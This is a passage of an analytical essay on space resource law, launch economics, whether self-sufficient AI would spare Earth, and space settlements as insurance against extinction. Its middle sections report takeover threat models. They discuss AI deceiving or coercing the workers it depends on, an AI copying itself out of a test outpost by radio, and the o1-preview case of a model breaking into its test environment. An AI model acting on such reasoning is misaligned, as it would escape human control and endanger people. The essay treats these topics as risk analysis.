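Self-replicating industry would strain these rules in ways that they were not designed to handle. The comparison with fishing depends on the remaining fish being able to breed, but a company could mine an entire asteroid without ever claiming it and leave nothing for anyone else. Safety zones could also shut others out, even if every extension were a reasonable precaution around working machinery. If a factory 120 metres across, the size of NASA's 1980 design, doubled its area every year, it would cover the whole Moon in 32 years, with half of the surface covered in the last year.

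Responsibility would also become less clear. The treaty makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to supervise them continuously, which would be much harder with a million factories than with one lander. Under a related convention of 1972, the state that launched an object is liable for the damage it causes. But a machine built on an asteroid by other machines was never launched from Earth, and lawyers could argue about whether the launch of the original machines counts.

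A state can also withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice. That was short notice even in 1967, and an industry that doubles every year would double once before the withdrawal took effect.

The Belfer Center's *New space race* calls the treaties an outdated foundation for a crowded and commercial space sector. Aganaba, in *Deriving meaning through treaty interpretation*, cites the reply that old treaties can still apply, and gives the example of the agreement that lets countries send each other post. Both views seem partly right. States could interpret "due regard" to limit how much of an asteroid belt or how large a safety zone one operator may take. But they would have to agree on that interpretation, and the leading country would have the least reason to agree.

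### What could reach Earth, and at what cost

Even a generous owner of space resources would have to get the benefits to people on Earth. The price of putting a kilogram into orbit has fallen from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, according to 80,000 Hours, and SpaceX is aiming for about $10. SpaceX and Blue Origin are investing heavily in very large rockets to lower the cost further, according to The Aerospace Corporation (2026).

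Computing is the easiest benefit to deliver to Earth, because its product is information, which weighs nothing. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* gives cheaper energy as the main reason to move AI computing into orbit, where sunlight is stronger and almost constant. The case depends on Starship cutting launch costs to about $100 a kilogram or less, according to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space?*, an interview about the same work.

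A rough calculation shows why that price matters. Suppose a 10-kilowatt AI server, with its solar panels and radiator, weighs 400 kg. On Earth, its electricity would cost about $35,000 over five years at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The middle column gives the cost of launching all 400 kg. The last column gives the launch cost of a satellite that beams power to the ground, assuming 10 kg for each kilowatt delivered, which would be very light.

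| Launch price per kilogram | Launching the server | Launching one kilowatt of beamed power |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $600,000 | $15,000 |
| $100 | $40,000 | $1,000 |
| $10 | $4,000 | $100 |

At a launch price of $100, launching the server costs about as much as the electricity it saves, and the owner still has to pay for the panels and radiator. A price of $10 would reduce the launch cost to about a tenth of the electricity savings.

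Beamed power has to compete with solar farms on the ground, which cost very roughly $4,000 per kilowatt of average output, before batteries. At $100 a kilogram, launch would cost a quarter of that, and the satellite and a large receiving station on the ground would have to fit within the rest. Launch prices usually refer to lower orbits than power satellites would probably need, so the true launch cost would be greater. Making the satellites in factories on the Moon could avoid most of this cost.

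Waste heat limits how much power could be beamed to Earth more firmly than cost does, because all of that power would end up as heat. The climate could tolerate at most about six doublings of energy use, which would provide about 160 kilowatts for each person alive, compared with 2.5 today. That would give everyone abundant energy, but it is a tiny fraction of what even a small part of a Dyson swarm would produce. Nearly all the Sun's energy would have to be used in space, and people on Earth could benefit from it only through information, or through income and influence as owners.

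Materials are the least promising thing to send to Earth from space. Launching a kilogram off the Moon takes less than one kilowatt-hour, a few cents' worth of electricity, but landing it safely on Earth is expensive. Even if packaging, steering and landing cost only $10 a kilogram, steel from space could not compete with steel from Earth, which sells for about $1 a kilogram. Platinum sells for tens of thousands of dollars a kilogram, which could cover the cost of delivery, but the world mines less than 200 tonnes a year and large deliveries would lower the price.

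Bulk deliveries would also heat the atmosphere. A kilogram that falls from the Moon's distance arrives at about 11 km per second and releases 60 megajoules of heat. If people replaced everything they now dig up with material from space, the landings would release about ten times as much heat as all human energy use does today.

Moving industry off Earth could give people cleaner air and water, less mining, and more land for other uses, even if little were shipped back. Chip plants and data centres are good candidates because their products are light or weightless. Cement works and steel mills would be poor candidates because most of what they make is used in construction on Earth.

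### Proposals for dividing or delaying the claims

Under the present rules, whoever first reaches a resource in space keeps what they extract. The most detailed alternative accompanies *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. The plan mainly proposes delaying superintelligent AI until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe what might follow. Everyone would receive claims to resources in space and could sell them, perhaps after a waiting period. Some resources would go to people who had behaved altruistically, and universal rights would forbid torture and slavery. The supplement also suggests distributing resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

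In the epilogue, rich people buy up other people's galaxies, so the distribution of wealth before advanced AI largely determines who owns the universe afterwards. The plan's justification is that even the poorest would be very rich by today's standards. One critic replies that the inequality would affect more than luxuries, because if energy can be turned into years of life, someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The critic compares the scheme to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few people ended up in control.

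The critic proposes forbidding sales, as many countries do with human organs. People could use their share or have machines mine it for them, but could not sell, pledge or lease it for long periods. This would prevent some trades that benefit both sides, but that seems worth accepting to keep ownership broad. Another suggestion is to allocate only the resources within 1,000 light years at first and decide on everything farther away later. That would hold back more than 99.9% of the Milky Way. But the first allocation would include the Sun, and the three-stage account implies that whoever dominated the Sun could dominate the rest. People could also copy themselves to claim more shares in later rounds, unless the rules counted all the copies as one person.

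Any such division assumes that property rights will last. *On owning galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to expect shares in an AI company to be exchangeable for galaxies after such an upheaval. Even if the rights did last, enforcing them between stars would be slow. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes partners so far apart that one might honour a bargain for two million years before learning that the other had cheated. It develops an idea from the supplement, that every probe sent to settle another system should carry a superintelligent AI to watch the settlers and enforce the rules. Whoever wrote those rules would have great power over the settlers.

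Other proposals focus on institutions that states could create now. UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University, recommends adding binding agreements on sharing resources to the Outer Space Treaty and setting up a tribunal like the one for the law of the sea. *How to Make the Future Better* proposes trying to prevent any single country from becoming dominant, for example by developing AGI through a multilateral project. This would address the problem earlier, while countries that are behind still have something to bargain with.

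*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that new institutions expire unless their members renew them. Its model is Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat operated under interim agreements for nine years, with negotiations for permanent ones starting after five. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. But an industry that doubled every year would grow 512-fold in nine years, so a space agreement would need much earlier reviews or a limit on growth between them.

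A more cautious view is that humanity should decide what it values before it expands into space. The philosopher Toby Ord has called for a "long reflection", a period of safety in which people work out their aims before taking irreversible steps. The supplement to *AI 2040* gives this view some support, since it accepts that even defining torture and slavery precisely might take advanced AI considerable thought. One reader asked why, if AI could solve those problems, the people dividing up space would not have it work on the other moral questions first.

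Waiting a century would put very little out of reach, because journeys to other galaxies would take millions or billions of years. But everyone would have to wait. If one group kept building during the century, it could own the Solar System before the reflection ended. Preventing that would require inspections of launches and space factories, and an authority able to act on the findings. That authority might itself refuse to give up power and become a form of lock-in. A pause that covered only probes to other stars would need much less policing, and people could still use nearby asteroids and sunlight. However, it would not settle how to divide the Solar System, which a rival could take over within decades.

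## Whether self-sufficient machines would leave Earth to people

Plans for dividing space among people assume that the machines working there obey their owners. AI systems with aims of their own might keep the resources for themselves, and might also take Earth. People would have some protection while the AI still needed them. After that, their safety would depend on what the AI wanted and how much it would lose by sparing them.

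### How long AI will need people

Today's AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply. If everyone died, the power would soon fail and the AI would stop. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra guesses that current AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. So an AI with the goal of staying in operation would have good reason not to harm them.

AI's need for tens of millions of workers would protect most people less than it seems, because that is about 1% of humanity or less. Those workers also need farmers and doctors, but AI could do without most people long before it could do without everyone. It could also take power while it still needed workers, by deceiving or threatening them. Cotra would like researchers to track how many people AI needs, because once the number fell to a few thousand, AI might find enough people who were willing to help or could be coerced.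 The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) points out that an AI already in control could wait until it needed nobody.

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient in as little as five years, far sooner than Lee expects. They disagree partly about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers each know how to keep a particular machine running. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable, and expects AI to get better at learning new jobs by trial and error. Lee also points out that the jobs that still needed people would be scattered around the world. Machines might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody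 would have to be there to do the rest.

The supply of robots is another limit, because factories have to build each one, as Denain and Rivière (2026) stress in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*. Suppose factories now make 10,000 humanoid robots a year, a figure Cotra uses. If production doubled every year, they would need about 13 years to build 100 million. To build that many in ten years, they would have to increase production about 2.6-fold each year. A small machine economy might need far fewer humanoids, and specialised machines could do much of the work.

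Cotra described a faster sequence in an October 2025 interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*. She expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer work in the early 2030s. Within another year or two, it could run mines and chip factories and carry out repairs without human labour. AI could start by using human workers to build the robots, so its reliance on people might peak shortly before it ended.

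### The argument that space is big enough for both

Optimists reply that self-sufficient machines would have no reason to fight over Earth. Their argument runs:

1. Space contains vastly more energy and material than Earth.
2. Machines can work there more easily than people can.
3. Taking Earth from people would be costly or dangerous for the AI.
4. The AI would therefore leave Earth alone and expand into space.

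Premise 1 is clearly true of energy, but less clearly true of rock. Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets and has 18 times the mass of Mercury. An AI that wanted only a thin Dyson swarm could build it from asteroids, but one that wanted to build as much as possible would eventually want Earth's rock too. It might even want the Sun, which, according to *On Eating the Sun*, contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years.

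Premise 3 depends on how strong the AI is. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people think. That difficulty could deter a weak AI, but a much stronger one would face less risk.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the AI would not have to choose between Earth and space. It could use both, as Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). An AI that weighed only its own aims would leave Earth to people if

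T + C + K > V + R

An AI's reasons to leave Earth to people are what it gains by trading with them, what it would lose by taking Earth from them, and how much it values them for their own sake. Its reasons to take Earth are what it could do with the resources and the danger people would pose if it spared them. The gains from trade fall sharply once machines are self-sufficient, and the losses from taking Earth fall as machines become stronger. Space is so large that Earth's resources would be worth little compared with everything else the AI could have, but they would still be worth something.

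### What sparing Earth would cost

*ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (2024), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known reply to the optimists. Yudkowsky notes that Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI building a complete Dyson swarm would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, which he could easily send to a stranger but has no reason to. Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the Solar System cannot protect people from an AI that does not care about them. An AI that did care could keep them alive even if resources were scarce, because eight billion human bodies run on only about 800 gigawatts.

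Several readers objected to Yudkowsky's comparison. One pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so one could correctly predict that he gives a little to others. Another noted that he cannot give $77 to everyone, while the AI would have only one Earth to spare. A third replied that a later AI might face similar claims from many predecessors, including older AI systems. Yudkowsky's point still holds because it is conditional. If an agent does not care about something, it will not give up even a little for it. The example does not show that AI would care so little.

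A gap in the swarm that let sunlight through to Earth would not be enough to keep the planet habitable. The energy the swarm used would become heat, which it would have to radiate away. If the swarm circled the Sun inside Earth's orbit and radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy from the swarm's infrared as it now receives from sunlight. Without a gap, Earth could stay warm, but plants cannot grow on infrared. With a gap, Earth would receive both the sunlight and the infrared, and would warm by roughly 50°C. The AI would therefore have to turn its radiators away from Earth or put up a screen. This might take few of its resources, but an AI that merely ignored people would not do it.

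The danger could also come long before a Dyson swarm, because the machines would start on Earth, where all existing mines, power stations and chip plants are. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Soares, considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth more important than the swarm.

Earth's resources would also be most valuable to the machines at this early stage. Soares recalls a rough figure that burning the living things on a square metre of ground yields ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. If that held for the whole planet, which is an overestimate because the oceans contain little living matter, the biosphere could power today's industry for about 240 years. The Sun gives off the same amount of energy in less than half a millisecond. The biosphere's energy might therefore be useful to a young machine industry, even though it would be negligible for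 a finished swarm.

People could also build a second superintelligent AI with different aims, which is the danger R in the inequality. Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them well enough to prevent this. The researcher Carl Shulman disagrees, and estimates that several AI police for every person would use little energy compared with a human body.

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on at least one AI wanting as much energy as it can get. He expects this because a company whose AI settled for one solar panel in the woods would call it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1-preview was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model got into the software running the test, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. The test is good evidence that training can make an AI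 persistent at a task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want all of the Sun's energy. Still, one ambitious AI among many might be enough unless the others stopped it.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano doubts that AI would be completely indifferent to people. He estimates that killing them would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, for example. Even a slight concern for people could therefore outweigh the gain from killing them.

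In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Galaxies move out of reach over billions of years, so the machines would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. Keeping people in shelters would take fewer resources than preserving Earth, and storing their minds as software would take fewer still. An AI with very little concern for people might therefore choose a form of survival that few of them would want.

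Delaying to protect people would set AI systems back much more if they were racing one another. If two industries double every year, one that pauses for a month ends up about 6% smaller than its rival. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. The rivals could all agree to wait, but people would then depend on the AI systems cooperating. Impatience would also make delay matter more. If an AI valued everything 10% less for each year of delay, waiting a month would lose it almost 1% of that value.

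Greenblatt puts the chance that AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%. He thinks such a motive would fail to protect them about one time in five, because of racing, impatience or neglect. He also allows for deaths during the takeover and for AI that actively wants to harm people. Overall, if AI took power against its developers' intentions, he expects about half of all living people would die and puts the chance of extinction at 25%. These estimates rest on little evidence, and a reader who found the reasoning sensible still gave no more than a 10 to 15% chance that AI would care even slightly.

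*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) collects an exchange about why AI might care slightly about people. Christiano points out that people devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures, although they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. Humans are our only example of highly intelligent minds, so he finds it odd to be confident that AI would care a million times less. AI also learns to imitate people, and training rewards it for behaving kindly.

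Soares replies that most of the many ways an AI could care about people would turn out badly for them. It might grant people's foolish wishes until they ruined themselves, or remake them into something it liked better. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness depends on many details of the human mind that a very different mind would probably not share. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the exchange, expects an AI's idea of kindness to change as the AI reflects on it, until it no longer gives special weight to existing people. Christiano answers that anyone trying to help others would normally notice if those people hated the result, and would try something else.

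During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive and alter them instead of killing them. Christiano seems right that one example of a kind species is enough to make near-certainty about extinction unreasonable, but a single example gives people little reason to feel safe.

### Trade and agreements

People might also secure their safety through trade. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours to make its own hot dogs and buns, and the other needs 50. If they specialise and trade, they need 25 and 45.

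The law of comparative advantage assumes, however, that both countries survive and keep their land. Suppose people could use Earth's sunlight to make goods worth 1 to an AI, while the AI could use the same light to make goods worth 100. The AI would gain by taking the light if doing so cost it less than 99. Similarly, horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but many were no longer worth the price of their hay.

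Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky's essay, argues that an AI could lose a lot by taking resources from people by force. People would resist, legal systems would punish it, and other AI systems would trust it less afterwards. This argument is good if many AI systems of similar strength trade with people and with one another. It is weaker if one AI becomes far stronger than the rest, or if the AI systems divide up the Solar System among themselves and leave people out.

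An agreement would therefore be easiest to reach before the machines were self-sufficient. Suppose an AI had a 10% chance of seizing the whole Solar System and would get nothing if it failed. If it cared only about its average gain, it would accept any guaranteed share above 10%, and people could keep Earth and most of the rest. If its chance of success were 90%, it would accept only a share above 90%. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would be more willing to accept deals.

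Both sides would have to trust each other to keep the agreement. An AI that signed because it needed people could break its promise once it no longer needed them, and people could shut the AI down after it had helped them. Inspections could protect people only while people could still punish cheating. After that, the agreement would hold only if the AI valued keeping its word or worried about how others would react.

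Greenblatt suggests that an AI might keep people alive because it expected to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. Nobody knows whether such aliens exist, so people would be unwise to rely on them.

### Survival without control

The forecasts differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what AI would want.

| What the AI wants | What happens to people | Who relies on this assumption |
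|---|---|---|
| A limited amount of energy and material | They keep Earth, unless another AI wants more | Optimists who think space is big enough |
| As much as possible, with no concern for people | They die once the AI can safely do without them | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| As much as possible, with slight concern for people | They may well survive, on Earth or in shelters, unless AI systems are racing | Christiano and Greenblatt |
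| Something particular from people or from Earth | Death or worse is possible, however cheap it would be to spare them | Greenblatt, who thinks it unlikely |

Only an AI with limited wants would leave much of space for people. Otherwise, people might survive but would have almost no say over anything beyond Earth.

Soares thinks this loss matters far more than whether some people survive on a spare asteroid. Shulman replies that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed. People who share Shulman's priority could find it reassuring that machines would give up little by sparing Earth. But the machines would give up little because Earth receives so little of the Sun's light, and people confined to Earth would have no more than that. This could count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone on Earth lived well.

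People might not fully control Earth. An AI that feared rivals would have to stop people from building them, which would mean monitoring laboratories and computers indefinitely. If Shulman is right that AI police would be cheap, it could easily do this. People might still elect governments and raise children as they liked, but they could not remove the AI or stop it from deciding to treat them differently.

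## Whether settlements in space protect against extinction

As long as everyone lives on Earth, a single disaster could kill everyone, whether its cause was an AI, a war or an asteroid. The insurance argument for settling space is that people living elsewhere might survive. Elon Musk has described Mars as a "backup drive" for humanity and wants to move a million people there, according to *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017).

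A settlement in space can protect humanity from extinction only if it can survive without Earth and the disaster that ruins Earth does not also ruin the settlement.

### What a second settlement is worth

Suppose a catastrophe that destroys every settlement at once has probability c, and each settlement otherwise has its own separate chance p of failing. With n settlements, counting Earth as one, the chance of losing all of them is

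c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

The table uses a c of 5% and a p of 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Settlements, including Earth | Chance of losing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 5.95% |
| 3 | 5.1% |
| Any larger number | Never below 5% |

The second settlement removes more than half of the risk, but the third removes less than one percentage point. After that, it makes more sense to reduce the shared danger, c, than to add settlements. Halving c while keeping two settlements would lower the total risk to about 3.5%, which adding settlements alone could not achieve.

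The figure for two settlements assumes that the second one doesn't need Earth. If it had an even chance of surviving alone, the risk of losing both would be 10.2%. If it were certain to fail without Earth, the risk would be 14.5%, the same as with no settlement.

Even with settlements in space, humanity's chance of surviving falls over time if the risk recurs. If the risk in the table applied to each century, and survivors always resettled the places they had lost, humanity would have a 4% chance of lasting 2,000 years on Earth alone. Three settlements would raise that chance to 35%, and an unlimited number would raise it to only 36%.

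Toby Ord similarly concludes in *The Precipice* (2020) that settlement would be helpful but far from sufficient. He accepts that spreading out protects against independent risks, but points out that many risks are not independent. Disease, war, tyranny and the lock-in of bad values would be somewhat more likely to affect one planet if they affected another. Hostile AI would probably affect them all, as would vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space itself that would destroy everything it reached.

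How independent a settlement must be depends on how long the disaster lasts. 80,000 Hours thinks settlements would become useful for recovery at roughly the point where they could sustain themselves, but a short disaster would require less. Settlers with five years of spare parts and a working ship could wait out a pandemic and then return to Earth. They would need full independence only if Earth stayed dangerous for longer than their supplies lasted.

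A settlement that had to last indefinitely would need far more people than a refuge on Earth. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) quotes the researcher Jason Matheny as noting that the Americas and Polynesia each had fewer than 100 founders. But those founders could breathe the air and hunt for food. A hundred people on Mars would have to produce their own air and food, as well as pumps, medicines and computer chips. They would probably need more people to run these industries than to avoid inbreeding.

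### Which disasters distance helps against

| Disaster | How far distance helps | Danger of killing everyone on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Almost completely | About one in a million per century |
| Pandemic | A great deal, if settlers can keep infected people out | Low, unless somebody designs the disease to kill everyone |
| Nuclear war | A great deal, if the settlement stays out of the war | Low at first, though famine could follow |
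| Hostile AI | Little, if the AI can travel | Strongly disputed |

Asteroid impacts are the clearest case for settlement, because an impact on Earth would not directly damage Mars. Lankhof's *Security Among The Stars* (2022), an essay on how settlement would change each major risk, concludes that settlement would also immediately reduce the danger from supervolcanoes. But these disasters are rare. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* gives the traditional estimate for an impact that causes human extinction, about one chance in 100 million per year, and puts the annual chance of the largest eruptions at about twice that. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, long enough for about ten such impacts, so natural disasters are a good reason to settle space eventually but a weak reason to do it soon.

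It is also uncertain whether an impact would kill everyone. The philosopher Ian Stoner, who opposes settling Mars because it would damage an object of scientific interest, jokes that the dinosaurs needed blankets, not a space programme. Gottlieb (2019) replies in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* that the real alternative to a space programme is a huge system of bunkers with provisions for thousands of years. That seems too pessimistic. Most of the dust from an impact would probably settle within years or decades, so people would need a great deal of stored food, but not enough for thousands of years.

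Distance helps against a pandemic mainly because the journey acts as a quarantine. A voyage to Mars takes more than six months, so most infections would cause symptoms on the way. The Moon is only three days away, so travellers could arrive before they felt ill. Someone might also design a disease with a very long incubation period, or carry a disease to a settlement on purpose.

Keeping people out can protect a population on Earth too. SpaceWar's *How will humans survive a global catastrophe?* (2022) reports on a study that counts China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. China has long land borders and hundreds of millions of city dwellers, so a refuge evidently need not be remote. But both places let the virus in later, after vaccines had become available. A refuge from a disease with no vaccine might have to stay closed for much longer.

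Stoner also argues that people would take war with them to Mars. Gottlieb answers that a nuclear war on Earth need not spread to Mars, which is true unless both sides have bases there. Such a war might not threaten extinction anyway. Beckstead cites a 1979 American government study, which estimated that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35 to 77% of Americans and 20 to 40% of people in the Soviet Union within 30 days. That would leave most of the world's people alive. The greater danger to humanity is that smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, and Mars would be safe from that.

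Distance therefore works best against disasters that would probably leave survivors on Earth anyway.

### Whether AI will arrive first

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI advances much faster than space settlement. Software can improve with few physical constraints, while spaceflight has to overcome limits on energy and materials and the dangers of space. He thinks superintelligent AI could exist within a few decades, but expects a self-sustaining settlement to take many decades and possibly centuries. If the AI proved fatal, everyone would therefore still be living on one planet.

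Garrett, an astronomer, suggests that this happens to almost every civilisation and that it explains why we have found no others. He uses the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

Here R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction with planets, and n_e is the number of suitable planets around each of those stars. Garrett multiplies these three to get about 0.1. The next three terms are the fractions of planets on which life, intelligence and technology develop, and on an optimistic view their product is also 0.1. N is then about 0.01 × L, where L is the number of years a civilisation lasts. If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at a time, and we would be unlikely to notice them.

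This is weak evidence about AI. Garrett notes that biologists prefer much lower values for the three middle terms. If the product of those terms were a thousand times smaller, N would be 1 even if civilisations lasted 100,000 years, and no deadly technology would be needed to explain the silence.

A hostile AI that outlived its makers would not explain the silence well either, since it could settle the galaxy itself. Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to this, so his explanation works best if the disaster destroys the machines too, as a nuclear war fought by AI might. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes the related objection that it is hard to see why a civilisation whose AI and industry can run on their own would not send out at least a few quiet probes or archives.

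Garrett's claim that superintelligent AI will probably arrive before self-sufficient settlements in space is much better supported than his explanation of why we have found no sign of other civilizations. Even the permanent lunar outpost that NASA plans for after 2032 would depend on Earth. AI could greatly speed up settlement, but the settlements would then come after the AI. They could protect people from later disasters, but not from the arrival of superintelligent AI.

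### Whether AI could follow people

Garrett thinks that several settlements would make humanity more resilient to AI, because some might survive a failure elsewhere and learn from it. He also suggests using remote outposts to test advanced AI without risking everyone. This would work only if the AI stayed at the outpost. But researchers would want to send their results home, and a capable AI might use the same radio link to copy itself or persuade someone to help it.

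*Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay replying to the philosopher David Thorstad's doubts about settlement, proposes that some settlements would cut off communication. An AI sent by radio can't spread unless somebody receives it and runs it. Out of ten settlements in the Solar System, a few might refuse all messages for religious reasons or out of fear, perhaps with an AI of their own to guard them. Even if only a few survived, humanity could have a long future.

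A reader of the essay objected that a hostile AI could send a weapon after the settlers. Spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and it is much easier to send a machine that kills people than a settlement that keeps them alive. The settlements would also be fragile, since one hole in a habitat can let out the air. The author replied that an AI would need strange motives to pursue people who had hidden so far away, and that defenders might see the weapon coming. But an AI that wanted all the material it could get would eventually have reason to take theirs.

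The reader seems to have the better argument if the AI is powerful enough to kill everyone on Earth, because Earth is the hardest place to wipe people out. Isolation would help more against a weaker AI that spread through computer networks, or one that had no use for distant places. The essay also imagines settlements surviving long after giving up modern technology. People could do that only on a planet with breathable air, and Earth is the only one known.

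Leaving for another star would not guarantee safety either. If a crewed ship took 424 years to reach Proxima Centauri, an AI's probe travelling ten times as fast could leave 380 years after the ship and still arrive first.

### Refuges on Earth

People could also survive many disasters in a refuge on Earth. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposes "surface-independence" as the ideal, where the refuge needs nothing from Earth's surface and is cut off from it. Such a refuge could be underground, underwater or in space. A refuge in space would be exceptionally isolated but very expensive.

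The table compares some options. The submarine figures come from Turchin and Green, who call them preliminary, and the Swiss bunker figures come from Beckstead.

| Refuge | People | Time without outside supplies | Extra cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss public bunkers | More than 7.6 million | 4.5 months of food | None | Exist |
| Nuclear submarines now at sea | About 1,000 | 3 to 4 months | None | Exist |
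| An old submarine, rebuilt | 100 to 300 | 6 months | About $1 billion | Existing technology |
| A new submarine designed as a refuge | 200 to 500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion | By 2030 at the earliest |
| A giant submarine "Ark" | 2,000 to 5,000 | 10 to 100 years | $20 to 100 billion | By 2040 at the earliest |
| Self-sustaining Mars settlement | Perhaps a million | Indefinite | Unknown | Decades away or more |

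The cheapest improvement would be to put more women, seeds, tools and practical books on military submarines. Turchin and Green think this would cost at most $100 million. Their estimate of $2 billion for a new submarine looks too low, since an American attack submarine costs more than $4 billion. Even at $4 billion each, the United States could have bought 23 submarines with the money it had spent on Artemis by early 2026.

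Beckstead doubts that refuges would make much difference. A refuge matters only if a disaster happens, the people inside survive, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that survivors outside cannot. Some disasters, including hostile AI, would be too powerful for any refuge. Others would leave so many survivors that a few hundred more would hardly matter. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already live in isolation and know how to feed themselves without modern industry. He thinks refuges would be most useful in a famine or social collapse, when a well-organised group with food and tools might achieve more than scattered survivors. Even then, he suspects that better protection against pandemics and plans for emergency food production would help more.

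His objections also apply to most space settlements. But people in a bunker or submarine eventually have to come out, so if Earth's surface stayed uninhabitable for centuries, a settlement that could sustain itself would be much more useful than a refuge with two years of food.

Readers of Lankhof's essay debated whether shelters would offer most of the benefits of space settlements for far less money. One defender of settlement replied that a careless resident could easily break a bunker's isolation by leaving a vent open or having food delivered. Such mistakes would quickly kill people in space, he argued, so settlers would learn to avoid them. He added that people want to go to space and might pay for it themselves, while hardly anyone is building shelters to save humanity. Baum and colleagues likewise suggest adding refuges to space missions that governments or companies would fly anyway.

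This would lower the cost of protecting against extinction, but it could also weaken the protection. A company on Mars would import chips from Earth as long as that cost less than making them, and Lankhof accepts that profit and resilience conflict. Somebody would have to pay for the unprofitable industries that a settlement needs only if Earth is gone.

### What machines would add

Self-replicating machines could provide those industries. If robots could make every part that a settlement used, it might need only a thousand people to survive without Earth, rather than the million that Musk has in mind. The machines could also arrive decades before the settlers, bury the habitats under soil, and run the air and water systems long enough to find most of the faults. They could build the rotating centres in Mars orbit that Gottlieb suggests in case pregnancy proves impossible in low gravity.

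If a catastrophe on Earth stopped shipments to a settlement, a factory that still imported its chips would only delay the settlement's end. Settlers with ten years' supply of chips would have ten years to learn to make their own or return to Earth.

Using the same AI in both places would also make Earth and the settlement more likely to fail together. A single software fault, or an AI with hidden aims, could disable Earth's industry and the settlement's air supply at the same time. In the earlier example, a second settlement would still reduce the total risk unless using the same AI raised the shared risk from 5% to more than 13.6%. An AI with different software and different developers would help keep the shared risk down, but the settlers would lose the convenience of a common system.

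Machines in space could help humanity recover even if nobody lived there. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, expects a very small group of survivors to start again with hunting and gathering, because their machines would soon break and they could not run the industry described in their books. A lunar factory that repaired itself would still have that industrial capacity. It could send tools, medicines and perhaps a new seed factory to Earth if it could build vehicles able to survive the landing.

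It could also store embryos. Turchin and Green imagine submarines after 2050 that carry frozen embryos and artificial wombs, with a limited AI to guide the recovery. This plan has the same difficulties as an embryo starship, but if some women survived, the embryos could be useful much sooner, because a group of 50 people could use them to increase its genetic diversity. The store would not have to be in space. Vivos, an American company that sells places in private shelters, planned a "Cryovault" of eggs and sperm for a similar purpose.

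### Whether machines alone would count as survival

If an asteroid killed everyone but factories on the Moon kept running, whether humanity had survived would depend on what people think is worth preserving. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. Under other definitions, humanity survives only if there are living humans.

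| Future | Human descent | Consciousness | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines raise children from embryos | Yes | Yes | Depends on their upbringing |
| Digital copies of human minds live on | Disputed | Unknown | Probably, at first |
| Conscious machines pursue aims that people would find worthless | No | Yes | No |
| Machines with no experiences continue human science and art | No | No | Partly |

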